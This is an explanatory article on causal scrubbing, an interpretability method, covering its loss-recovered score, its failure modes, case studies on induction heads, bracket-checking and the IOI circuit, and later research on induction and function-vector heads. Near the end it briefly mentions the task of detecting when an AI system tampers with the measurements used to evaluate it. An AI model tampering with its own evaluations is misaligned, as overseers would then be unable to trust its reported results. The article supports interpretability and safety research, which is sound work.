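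A network normally runs on one input, which reaches every part. A scrubbed run needs different inputs on different paths, so causal scrubbing "treeifies" the graph. Wherever several later nodes use the same output, each gets its own copy of the computation that produces it, all the way back to the input.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* works through a model with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input:

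G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The output of f₀ appears twice, since it goes both to f₁ and straight to the end. The treeified version gives each appearance of x its own copy:

G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

The four copies correspond to the four paths: around both layers (x₀), through the first only (x₁), through the second only (x₂) and through both (x₃). When all four copies equal x, the result matches the original model's. To test whether the second layer uses the first layer's output, a researcher replaces only x₃.

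A path can go through each layer or around it, so every extra layer doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small's 24 attention and MLP layers give 2²⁴, or about 17 million paths, even without separating the heads or token positions. The algorithm avoids building the whole tree by running each unimportant part on a single example and following separate paths only within the interpretation. Even so, in the discussion under the original post, Redwood Research acknowledges that the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. Testing one of its hypotheses, about a small model that classifies strings of parentheses, combined up to 51 different inputs in one run.

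### Loss recovered

To turn the comparison into a score, the researchers place the scrubbed model's loss on a scale between two others:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model) × 100%

L_model is the intact model's loss. L_random is the loss after shuffling the labels among the examples while keeping the model's outputs. This is also the expected loss from scrubbing under the trivial hypothesis that the model's output is unrelated to its input. A score of 0% means that the explanation does no better than this hypothesis, and 100% means that the scrubbed and intact models have the same average loss.

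Redwood Research warns that the percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction, since it can fall below 0% or above 100%. Suppose L_model is 0.5 and L_random is 2.5. A scrubbed loss of 1.0 gives a score of 75%. If the swaps push the model towards wrong answers more often than shuffled labels would, the loss might be 3.0, which gives −25%. If the swaps remove something that was hurting the model, the loss might be 0.3, which gives 110%. A score above 100% is therefore evidence of an error in the hypothesis, just as a lower score would be.

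The baseline also affects how impressive a score is. A confident model has a very high loss on shuffled labels, which makes L_random large. For example, if a model gives the right one of two equally common answers a probability of 0.999, its loss is 0.001 on the correct labels and about 3.45 on shuffled ones. A scrubbed model that always gave both answers a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a score of 80%, despite doing no better than chance. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* warns of this effect for a similar score and suggests comparing with the loss of an uninformed guess instead.

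Percentages from different experiments may not be comparable. In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, 0% is the loss when only the induction heads receive a different text (0.213), and 100% is the intact model's loss (0.160). That scale covers only the induction heads' contribution, while the shuffled-label scale covers everything the model has learned about the task.

Comparing average losses can also hide large changes in what the model computes. A reader of Redwood Research's appendix imagines a model that has learned sin(x) and is tested on data where the right answer is always 0. If scrubbing turned its output into cos(x), the average squared error would stay the same and the score would be 100%. The reader proposes comparing the scrubbed outputs directly with the original ones. One of the developers replies by recommending that f be chosen to fit the question. If the aim is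 to explain why the model computes sin(x), for example, f could measure the distance from sin(x).

Comparing outputs isn't a complete solution either. The researchers give the example of a model that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). An explanation with only one of these terms would match every output but miss two thirds of the mechanism. Comparing outputs would also penalize an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise, which the researchers don't think an explanation has to account for. Their preference for average loss makes sense for explaining why a model performs well, but it is riskier for explaining what the model computes on each input.

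A few months after publication, a developer commented on the original post that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret these scores. They proposed checking whether an explanation helps with another task, such as finding inputs that fool the model.

### The case for resampling

When researchers claim that a part of a model doesn't matter, they usually mean that later parts don't use its activations for information about the current input. Later parts may still rely on the activations having their usual range and pattern. Causal scrubbing tests this claim by resampling, which preserves the distribution of activations but breaks their connection to the input. Redwood Research rejects the stronger reading, that the model never uses the part's output at all, because testing it by inserting enormous numbers would wreck real models.

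Zero and mean ablation also change the distribution, and Redwood Research describes several ways this can mislead. The model wasn't trained to handle values that the part doesn't normally produce, so their effect on performance may be accidental. Suppose a model that estimates some quantity happens to give higher answers when an irrelevant part is set to its mean. Mean ablation will then make the part look useful on examples where the model already guesses too high, and harmful on examples where it guesses too low.

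Mean ablation can also make an important part look irrelevant. The researchers imagine a model with parts M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout. It normally uses M1 and M2, but relies on M3 when dropout switches M2 off. If M2's average output is zero, mean ablation affects the rest of the model just as dropout does. M3 takes over, performance hardly changes, and M2 seems unnecessary. Under resampling, M2 stays active but carries information about a different example, so performance falls.

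This argument is a convincing reason to use resampling to test whether the model uses the information in M2. It's a weaker reason to treat the size of the fall as a measure of M2's importance, since some of the fall comes from the false information that Li and Janson call spoofing. Resampling also doesn't entirely solve the problem of unfamiliar values. Each borrowed activation is one that the part produces on a real example, but a scrubbed run combines activations from many examples, and the combination may never occur in practice. The researchers accept that the inputs to a treeified model should keep some of their usual correlations, though they aren't sure which ones matter.

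### Claims the test can't check

The permitted swaps depend only on which examples share a value, so two features that always occur together in the dataset permit the same swaps and get the same score. For example, if every capitalized word in a dataset is a first name and every first name is capitalized, scrubbing can't distinguish a name detector from a capital-letter detector. Redwood Research adds that even if the two features are only highly correlated, the score will give little sign that a hypothesis has picked the wrong one.

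The values must also match exactly. When a part encodes a continuous quantity, the algorithm can't swap activations between examples with nearly equal values, even though that would be a natural test. The researchers call this inconsistent, because they require perfect matches for swaps but accept explanations with imperfect scores. They have tried a generalized version in which a hypothesis assigns probabilities to swaps, but haven't settled some basic questions, such as how to combine two hypotheses.

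If a hypothesis is very specific, the algorithm may have no other text to swap in. The researchers give the example of a claim about texts with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. A web dataset probably contains only one such text. The algorithm can then only replace the text with itself, which changes nothing, so a good score provides no evidence for the hypothesis. Researchers could avoid this by constructing matching texts instead of searching for them.

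### How a wrong hypothesis can score well

Other limits matter more because they let a wrong or incomplete explanation score too well. One arises when parts of the model suppress a shortcut, as the negative name movers may do in the IOI circuit. On examples where the shortcut works, suppressing it only hurts performance. Suppose the heads in a hypothesis add 4 to the logit difference, an undiscovered head adds 1, and inhibitory heads subtract 1, for a total of 4. Scrubbing the undiscovered and inhibitory heads removes their effects on average, so the total stays at 4 and the explanation looks complete.

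Scrubbing can also reduce the total error by removing correlations between individual errors. When a network stores several features in the same neurons, they interfere with one another and add noise to the output. If two noise terms are always equal and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4. If the hypothesis allows them to be drawn from different examples, they become independent, and the variance of the sum falls to 2. Under a squared-error loss, this noise then adds half as much to the scrubbed model's loss as to the original model's. That reduction can offset the increase in loss caused by leaving a useful part of the network out of the hypothesis.

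A hypothesis can even slip in information that the model doesn't have. In an example from Redwood Research, a model must guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code that it can't compute. Half of the rounds are easy and half are hard:

| Round | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The model does best by guessing in easy rounds, where it averages 0.5 points, and answering "I don't know" in hard ones. Its overall average is 0.25. One false hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess in easy rounds and the correct answer in hard rounds. If the correct answer in a hard round is 1, the algorithm may draw any example for which the hypothesis predicts an output of 1. Half of these are hard rounds, in which the model answers "I don't know". The other half are easy rounds in which the model guessed 1, which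 is the correct answer for the original hard round. The scrubbed model therefore scores 10 points in half of the hard rounds, for an average of 5. Its average in easy rounds falls to 0.25, but its overall average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6.

A jump that large would at least be noticeable. A smaller gain is more dangerous because it can offset an omission elsewhere and leave the score near 100%. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* later constructed cases where gains and losses cancelled out this way.

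### An adversary who adds detail

Redwood Research doubts that any efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. Its researchers compare interpretability to arguments that later evidence can overturn, and they propose looking for that evidence deliberately. After someone proposes a hypothesis, an adversary may make it more specific in whatever way changes the scrubbed result most. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original and the adversary's version permit it. If the added detail is true and changes the result considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important.

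This would expose all three errors above. In the guessing game, the adversary adds that the model distinguishes easy rounds from hard ones. The algorithm then has to replace hard rounds with other hard rounds, and the average falls from about 2.6 back to 0.25. When the adversary adds the inhibitory heads to the hypothesis, the logit difference falls from 4 to 3, which shows that a positive contribution is missing. In the noise case, the adversary requires both terms to come from the same example, and the variance returns to 4.

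A developer's comment on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* describes the same idea more simply. A hypothesis permits many sets of swaps, and one can test it with the most random set or with the set that makes it look worst. Another commenter points out that an even harsher test would always use the single worst replacement, which no combination of hypotheses can reproduce. One of the post's contributors expects that a test based on the worst result would avoid the post's main false positives, but suspects that it would reveal less about how wrong a hypothesis is.

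When the researchers described the adversarial version, it was still a proposal with a serious gap. Both sides may redraw the model's graph, and the results may differ so much in shape that nobody knows how to combine the hypotheses. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this freedom to redraw graphs one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach. But researchers need it to express most of the claims they want to test. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose work influenced the method, had spent some time on essentially the same problem without solving it.

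## What causal scrubbing found when applied to known explanations

Redwood Research published causal scrubbing with two case studies, one on induction heads and one on a small model that checks brackets. A researcher who had worked on the IOI paper later ran it on the IOI circuit. In all three cases, the researchers started from an explanation they already had some reason to believe, and the model lost a substantial part of its performance when they made all the permitted swaps together.

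### Induction heads in a two-layer model

The researchers studied a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. They used attention patterns to identify heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as the previous-token head. Their test data were passages of web text, each ending in a token after which copying tends to predict the next token better than word-pair statistics do. They didn't check whether copying gives the right answer in any particular passage, because they also wanted to explain what determines when the model copies.

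In the scores below, 0% is a loss of 0.213, which the model gets when its two induction heads are run on an unrelated passage, and 100% is the intact model's loss of 0.160.

The textbook account implies that an induction head's values (what it copies) and queries (what it looks for) depend only on the token at their own position. It also implies that the head's keys (what it matches against) depend only on the previous-token head, which always passes on the token one place back. To test each claim, the researchers fed the induction heads a different passage through every route that the claim treats as irrelevant.

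The claim about values recovered 90% of the loss, the one about keys 79% and the one about queries 51%. Testing all three together recovered 35%, which is lower than any of the individual scores and a good reason to make the swaps simultaneously.

Redwood asked some of the researchers who wrote the induction-heads paper to guess the combined score. Their guesses were roughly right, so they evidently knew that the short account left a lot out. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote that the results showed that induction heads were not the simple circuit many people had claimed.

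### Five attempts at a better account

The researchers then revised the hypothesis step by step, using each score to look for what they had missed.

| Hypothesis | Values | Keys | Queries | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 90% | 79% | 51% | 35% |
| 1. All first-layer heads contribute, with attention patterns from another passage | 97% | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| 2. Keys and queries draw on the last three tokens | 97% | 91% | 87% | 76% |
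| 3. Four first-layer heads run without any scrubbing | 97% | 97% | 98% | 91% |
| 4. Three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. The previous-token head has "typical" and "atypical" positions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The researchers made Refinement 1 because attention heads often attend partly to the current position. This changes the token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads have probably learned to use the changed version. The researchers therefore let every first-layer head contribute, but still took these heads' attention patterns from the other passage. The induction heads could then rely on where the first-layer heads usually attend, but not on how they respond to the current passage.

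Refinement 2 allowed for longer matches. An induction head may respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match (X A B … X A) than when only one does, or it may copy only certain kinds of token. The researchers tried several sets of positions, and the current token plus the two before it was the smallest set that captured nearly all of the effect.

Some of the remaining gap came from heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. These copies can be anywhere in the preceding text, so an attention pattern taken from another passage puts weight on the wrong positions. In refinement 3, the researchers stopped scrubbing these three heads and the previous-token head. They were happy with the resulting score of 91% but not with the hypothesis, since the score had risen only because the hypothesis no longer made any claim about how the four heads work.

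Refinement 4 restored a claim about three of them. A first-layer head takes only the token embeddings as input, and in this model position information doesn't enter the values. Attending to an earlier copy of "Democratic" therefore produces the same output as attending to the current "Democratic". The researchers split each of the three heads' outputs into what the head would output if it attended only to the current token, plus an error. They kept the first term and scrubbed the error when computing the queries. The queries' score fell only from 98% to 97%. The overall score fell to 86% because the researchers had also gone back to scrubbing the previous-token head.

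In an appendix, they recovered some of that loss too. The previous-token head sometimes attends to other tokens, for instance after a curly quotation mark, "a" or "an", or when the current token is a period or "to". Refinement 5 labels such positions atypical and allows swapping attention patterns only between positions with the same label. This raised the score to 89%, although the researchers say the hypothesis is clearly somewhat wrong because it groups together different kinds of deviation.

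The increase from 35% to 86% or 89% is progress mainly in explaining where the induction heads get their information. The refined hypotheses specify which heads and positions matter but leave open most of what the model computes from them. For example, refinement 2 supports the claim that the last three tokens matter but does not show how the head combines them. The scores also depend on the choice of passages, and are lower when the researchers include every token instead of only those after which copying tends to help.

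Alexandre Variengien, who worked at Redwood, discusses the textbook account in *Some common confusion about induction heads*. He expects that the textbook paths would recover the most loss if one had to choose a single path each for the keys, queries and values. But the model also uses many other paths whose function is unclear. He doesn't know whether to call the account mostly true with details missing, or a description of only a small part of what the heads do.

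### A model that checks brackets

Redwood's other case study used a model with a much more clearly defined task. Researchers had trained a three-layer transformer, with two heads per layer, to decide whether a string of up to 40 round brackets is balanced, meaning every opening bracket has a matching closing one. It was right on 99.99% of the random strings used for the test, with a loss of 0.0003.

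According to the explanation, the model combines two checks:

- **Count test:** the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 perform this test.
- **Depth test:** reading from right to left, there are never more opening than closing brackets so far. Head 2.1 performs this test.

For example, "())(" starts correctly and has two brackets of each kind, so it passes the count test. It fails the depth test at once, because its last bracket is an opening one.

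The researchers first tested only the claim about which heads perform which check, then added claims about how the heads do it.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Which heads perform which test | 93% |
| The same, plus how the model does the count test | 88% |
| Which heads perform which test, plus how the model does the depth test | 84% |
| All of these claims | 72% |

More detailed claims allow more swaps, so we should expect some decline unless the claims are exactly right. The researchers concluded that their explanation was reasonable but subtly wrong in several ways.

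The researchers found it hard to tell from a score alone whether an explanation was missing anything. Their first version of the count test left out the condition that the string must start with an opening bracket, and it still scored 88%. That score looked like a sign of a mistake only after they added the condition and the score rose to 93%. Strings with equal numbers of both brackets usually also start with an opening bracket, or fail in some other way that the model detects, so the test scored nearly as well without the condition.

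The detailed claim about the count test had a similar problem. The researchers proposed that head 0.0 works out the proportion of opening brackets and that heads 1.0 and 2.0 use its output at the first bracket, and this hypothesis recovered 88%. When they instead gave head 0.0 a random string, as if its output didn't matter to the count test, the score was still 84%. The evidence for head 0.0's role is therefore only the four-point difference between the two experiments, which the researchers considered significant.

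The depth test was difficult for a different reason. Head 2.1 signals "unbalanced" if it detects a failure anywhere in the string, and the scrubbed run draws a separate replacement for each position, up to 40 in all, so a single activation that wrongly suggests a failure can change the answer. The first version of the depth hypothesis, which assumed that head 0.0 attends only to the current and later brackets, scored 77%. Accounting for the fact that the head also gives some attention to earlier brackets raised the score to 84%.

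The researchers could also raise the score from 77% to 84% without correcting anything, by splitting the input at each position into several terms and drawing each term from a different string. This makes the hypothesis more specific, so the score should have fallen or stayed the same. It rose because mixing terms from different strings diluted the false signs of failure. The researchers rejected the gain because the hypothesis also permits drawing all the terms at a position from one string, which brings the score back to 77%. An adversary of the kind Redwood had proposed would choose that version.

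### Worse than a constant guess

A more basic problem, raised in a comment on the bracket results, is that the full hypothesis had a higher loss than a model that ignores its input. The hypothesis scored 72% with a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the test strings were balanced, so a model that always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.573.

The percentage looks good because the intact model is so confident that shuffling the labels, which sets the 0% mark, produces a loss of 4.30. On this scale, the constant guess would score about 87%, which is higher than the 84% and 72% hypotheses and nearly as high as the 88% one.

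The developers agreed that they should have included this comparison, but said the result was still meaningful. The scrubbed model keeps the original model's confidence, so it is penalized heavily whenever a swap makes it wrong. They expected that just rescaling its outputs to reflect its new error rate would make it much better than the constant guess. One commenter replied that nobody else should be expected to care about results worse than a constant guess without very extensive justification.

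The accuracy figures partly support the developers. With the detailed count-test claims, the scrubbed model had a loss of 0.56, hardly better than the constant guess, but it classified 87% of the strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". So useful information survived the swaps, even though the loss did not reflect it. This still doesn't justify reading 72% as the share of the mechanism that the researchers had explained.

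### The indirect-object circuit

Variengien, a co-author of the IOI paper, also ran causal scrubbing on the circuit from that paper. Each run used the original sentence and a second one with the same template but random names. The circuit's paths received the original sentence, and everything else received the second.

In the more lenient version, Variengien let all the MLPs pass on information about the original sentence along every path, since the paper had treated them as black boxes. Attention heads could do so only if they belonged to the circuit, and only at the positions and through the inputs (keys, queries or values) shown in its diagram. The average logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the intact model's.

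The stricter version preserved only the direct connections between the circuit's heads and limited which MLPs the name movers could read from. It still left some routes that the paper hadn't explained unrestricted, such as those feeding the S-inhibition heads' queries. The logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22%.

Both results varied widely from sentence to sentence. The standard deviation was 57 percentage points in the lenient version and 64 in the strict one, compared with about 30 for the intact model. Variengien suspected that different names activate different structures inside GPT-2 small, but had not confirmed this. With 100 sentences, the averages should be accurate to within roughly 6 points (one standard error), so the drop from 50% to 22% is probably not due to sampling error. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the spread implies that the scrubbed model preferred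 the wrong name in about a fifth of sentences in the lenient version and more than a third in the strict one, compared with less than 1% of IOI sentences for the intact model.

Variengien gave two reasons why these scores are so far below the paper's 87% for faithfulness: resampling did more damage here than mean ablation, and scrubbing, unlike the faithfulness test, blocks routes that the circuit diagram leaves out. For example, it stops the name movers from bypassing the S-inhibition heads and reading the induction heads' output at the second "John" directly.

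The experiments don't separate the two effects, so it is unclear how much of the gap reflects a fault in the explanation. The circuit may be about as good as the paper suggested if resampling causes most of the gap, but if blocked shortcuts cause most of it, the diagram omits many important connections. Variengien lowered his opinion of the explanation, though not enough to strongly question the paper's claims. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for the task, and that many other paths also matter but have no short description.

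### Modular addition and other small models

Some explanations did much better. Lawrence Chan, another of the method's developers, wrote his own version of causal scrubbing to check published explanations of toy models that do modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder, as on a clock). Chan reported that the explanations held up quite well, but gave no score. Other researchers used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two public challenges to work out what a small network computes.

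These successes show that the method doesn't reject every explanation. They also suggest why language models are harder to explain. Modular addition has an exact mathematical rule, and a network trained only on that task gains little from learning anything else. Even the two-layer model with the induction heads had to predict ordinary web text, where many weak cues can each improve a prediction slightly. But the bracket task has an exact rule too, and the detailed explanation of that model scored poorly, so a simple task doesn't guarantee a good result.

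### What a partial score means

Nanda welcomed causal scrubbing when it came out but worried that it was too strict a standard for calling something a legitimate circuit. Shlegeris, a developer of the method, soon had second thoughts about what the scores meant. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but the actual scores were low enough that "partially correct" seemed a better description. (He remembered them as about 20% and 50%; the published scores were 35% and 72%.) He didn't know how much a partially correct explanation was worth, and thought it could be good enough for AI safety work or so incomplete as to be useless.

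The disagreement continued a year later in a written debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). Ryan Greenblatt and Shlegeris argued from Redwood's experience, and Nanda defended the field.

They disagreed even about whether induction heads exist. The Redwood side denied that there are heads "well explained by the hypothesis that they do induction". One of them suggested that the hypothesis might explain less than 1% of what such heads do. Nanda thought this was far too low and proposed replacing the head with a short program that does strict induction, and measuring how much of the loss this recovers compared with mean-ablating the head. The Redwood side then guessed 10–20%, which they considered consistent with their scrubbing results. Nanda's test would be harsher than the one that gave 35%, because scrubbing restricts the head's inputs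 but keeps its weights.

Nanda agreed that these heads do other things besides induction, and that induction comes in many variants. But he saw the heads as evidence that models have some structure people can understand. Researchers could have found an incomprehensible mess in which no head was more relevant to induction than any other, but they didn't. Nanda and Redwood could accept the same scores because Nanda was comparing the explanation with knowing nothing, while Redwood was comparing it with a full account.

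Greenblatt wanted explanations of large models to meet a standard of about 99%, because most of a language model's improvement over a crude baseline comes from simple things such as basic grammar. GPT-2 small achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over a mean-ablated model, even though GPT-4, released in 2023, is far more capable. Greenblatt roughly estimated that an explanation that recovers less than 98% of GPT-4's advantage over simple word statistics describes a model no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Such an explanation might leave out the abilities that make GPT-4 more capable and potentially more dangerous.

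Nanda called this a compelling point, but doubted that researchers need anything close to 99%. Much of the important difference between two models may be in a few places where one gets the answer right and the other doesn't, and an explanation could cover those places without covering the rest. He also pictured models as big stacks of boring heuristics that interact in complicated ways, which would make 99% extraordinarily hard to reach. Greenblatt's argument is strongest when the goal is to show that a model contains no hidden dangerous behavior, since the unexplained remainder could contain it, and weaker when the goal is to explain a single behavior, since a score on all web text is not the relevant measure.

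Nanda also suggested that some of the lost performance may come from the ablation itself, which puts the model in a somewhat unfamiliar state. The Redwood side asked why one should blame the ablation when the explanation could be wrong. Nanda was open in principle to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, or fitting a linear function on top of it, which might remove the damage caused by unfamiliar values. Both approaches have difficulties. A retrained model, for example, might learn to compensate for a real gap in the explanation.

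Nanda offered the account of head 10.7 of GPT-2 small in *Copy Suppression* as the best example of an explanation for a single part of a language model. The account recovered 77% of the head's effect across ordinary text, but only 30–40% when the researchers made it more specific. The Redwood side did not regard 30–40% as a complete explanation. As with the brackets, a broad description of a part's role scores well, but the score falls as researchers try to specify how the part performs that role.

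The participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* did not reach agreement. In the comments, John Wentworth supported 99% as an everyday standard but argued that findings can be useful before they add up to a complete mechanism. Rohin Shah replied that the field already tries to find small sets of parts, and that such sets don't reach 99% even for a single behavior.

### Redwood's change of course

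When Redwood Research released causal scrubbing, its researchers expected to use it in much of their future interpretability work, but they stopped doing interpretability work a few months later. In a January 2024 review, Shlegeris described the paper's main contribution as negative results and credited those results with much of the decision to stop. He was glad that Redwood had stopped this work and wished it had never started.

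By then he believed that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything beyond a toy model, or was likely to, so measuring faithfulness no longer seemed very important to him. He again recommended judging methods by how well they do on practical tasks, such as detecting when an AI system has tampered with the measurements used to evaluate it.

He still considered causal scrubbing the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. He thought others had not adopted it because it is fairly annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and researchers in the field care too little about checking their explanations. Chan replied that there had been some follow-up, especially on toy models, but agreed that the poor scores had discouraged people.

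The case studies don't settle whether Redwood was right to leave. They cover a few small models, and although the scores show that particular explanations were incomplete, they don't rule out better ones. In the induction case, a few rounds of revision closed most of the gap but made the explanation longer and harder to understand. Shlegeris's conclusion also depends on his judgment that this added complexity would become prohibitive in larger models.

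Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also scaled back his hopes for the field. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, he said he had once hoped it would fully reverse-engineer AI models but now saw it as one useful tool among many.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Barez and colleagues still list causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to check a circuit. The other is interchange interventions, which also swap activations between inputs but include swaps that should change the answer, to check whether it changes as the explanation predicts. They say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behavior. This range isn't directly comparable to the scrubbing scores, which measure loss recovered.

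Resampling, one part of causal scrubbing, has spread more widely than the full algorithm. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation. A researcher can use resampling on a single head without writing a formal hypothesis or following separate inputs along every path.

Redwood had also hoped that AI systems would one day write explanations for causal scrubbing to check. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested whether language-model agents could explain circuits that researchers had already located. The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses grounded in the evidence but often failed to validate them because they planned incomplete tests or made errors when running the code. The paper recommends using these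 agents as assistants for now and keeping their failed and unfinished experiments visible to human reviewers.

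## Induction heads and in-context learning in larger models

The 35% score for the textbook account came from two heads in a two-layer model. Earlier in 2022, Olsson and colleagues had made the much broader claim that induction heads might be "the mechanism for the majority of all" in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning is a model's use of information in its prompt without any change to its weights. The researchers called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

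Olsson and colleagues proposed that the heads that copy repeated random tokens also make approximate matches. If B followed A earlier in the text and something similar to A now appears, such a head would promote something similar to B. For example, it could help translate a sentence by finding the word in the original that matches the one just translated and promoting a translation of the word after it.

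### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers use the term "in-context learning" in two ways. One is few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains examples of a task and the model applies the pattern to a new case, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". The other is the fall in a model's loss over the course of a text, as the model has more context to draw on.

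Olsson and colleagues used the second sense because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. They compared a model's average loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) later called this gap the token-loss difference, to avoid confusion with few-shot accuracy.

The original results already suggested that the token-loss difference does not always track few-shot ability. After an early stage of training, the difference was about 0.4 in every model with more than one layer, from tiny two-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. (A fall of 0.4 in loss makes the actual next token about 1.5 times as probable, on a geometric average.) The larger models predicted better throughout, but they gained most of their lead within the first ten tokens of the text. Few-shot ability improves with size, so the token-loss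 difference, which hardly varies with size, is probably a poor measure of it.

The in-context learning score can rise when a model gets worse. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that removing most heads other than induction heads increased the score. They attribute this to tokens that can be predicted from either general knowledge or context. When the model gets worse at using general knowledge, context can contribute more to predicting those tokens.

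### Six lines of evidence

The researchers studied 34 transformers at many points during training. Their case has six parts:

1. Induction heads form early in training, in the same narrow window (roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens) in which the token-loss difference jumps from under 0.15 to about 0.4. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, don't make the jump.
2. Changing the architecture shifts both events together. The researchers let each head blend the previous token's key into the current one, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. One-layer models then made the jump, and two-layer models made it earlier.
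3. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduces the token-loss difference. In small attention-only models, almost all of it appears to come from these heads.
4. In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that copy random sequences also make more abstract matches. When each line of a text followed one of four templates, one head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type.
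5. The weights of small models show how induction heads work, and the same mechanism could in principle match abstract features instead of exact tokens.
6. Large models go through the same changes during training as small ones, which suggests that the mechanism is the same.

Olsson and colleagues rated the strength of this evidence themselves:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
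|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence for large models is weaker mainly because the researchers had no ablations of their full-scale models. The alternative explanation they found most compelling was that other heads that combine information across layers form in the same period of training and account for more of the in-context learning in larger models. They also pointed out that their argument is stronger for when induction heads form than for the end of training, since the mechanism could change while the in-context learning score stays the same.

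### Ablating induction heads in larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested few-shot learning in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by how strongly each showed the induction attention pattern on repeated random tokens, then mean-ablated the top 1% or 3%. As a control, they ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

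In one task, the examples labelled four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters (X H X H) and "Bar" if they were random. In another, the labels distinguished fruit–animal word pairs from furniture–profession pairs. The table shows accuracy with ten examples; guessing would give 50%.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% | Top 3% ablated | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
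| Llama, letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2, letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

Removing about ten of Llama's 1,024 heads eliminated roughly three quarters of its advantage over guessing on the letter task. Crosbie and Shutova also measured how much better the models did on ordinary language tasks with ten examples than with none. When Llama had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, ablating the top 1% of heads cut this benefit by 64%, while ablating random heads cut it by 12%. The induction heads mattered more than random ones on most tasks, but not when Llama had to detect hate speech.

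The researchers also left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one, such as the labels after earlier colons. Blocking this attention in the top 1% of heads reduced Llama's accuracy on the letter task to 65.3%, nearly as low as when the heads were removed. They concluded that these heads work mainly by induction, but another kind of head also relies on attention to earlier labels.

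### Function-vector heads

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads that carry a compact summary of the task in the prompt. To score a head, researchers average its output over prompts for one task, insert that average into a prompt with shuffled example labels, and measure how much this restores the right answer. Adding the combined output of the best heads, called the function vector, to a run without useful examples often makes the model perform the task.

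These function-vector heads attend most strongly to the answers in the examples. Some are also induction heads, while others show no induction pattern on repeated random tokens. Crosbie and Shutova's top heads may therefore have included some that were both induction and function-vector heads, and blocking attention to earlier labels would have disrupted both mechanisms.

Yin and Steinhardt distinguished induction heads from function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They defined each type as the top 2% of heads on its score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa, so when the researchers ablated one type, they spared the top 2% of the other. They mean-ablated between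 1% and 20% of heads, then measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks and the token-loss difference on ordinary text.

Without this precaution, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. With it, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it severely. In the smallest model, removing either type had about the same effect. By contrast, the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

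The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because their score measures an effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures only where a head attends. Yin and Steinhardt chose heads on one set of tasks and tested them on another, but the function-vector score and the test still measure closely related things. This bias could explain why function-vector heads matter more than induction heads, but not why induction heads matter no more than random ones.

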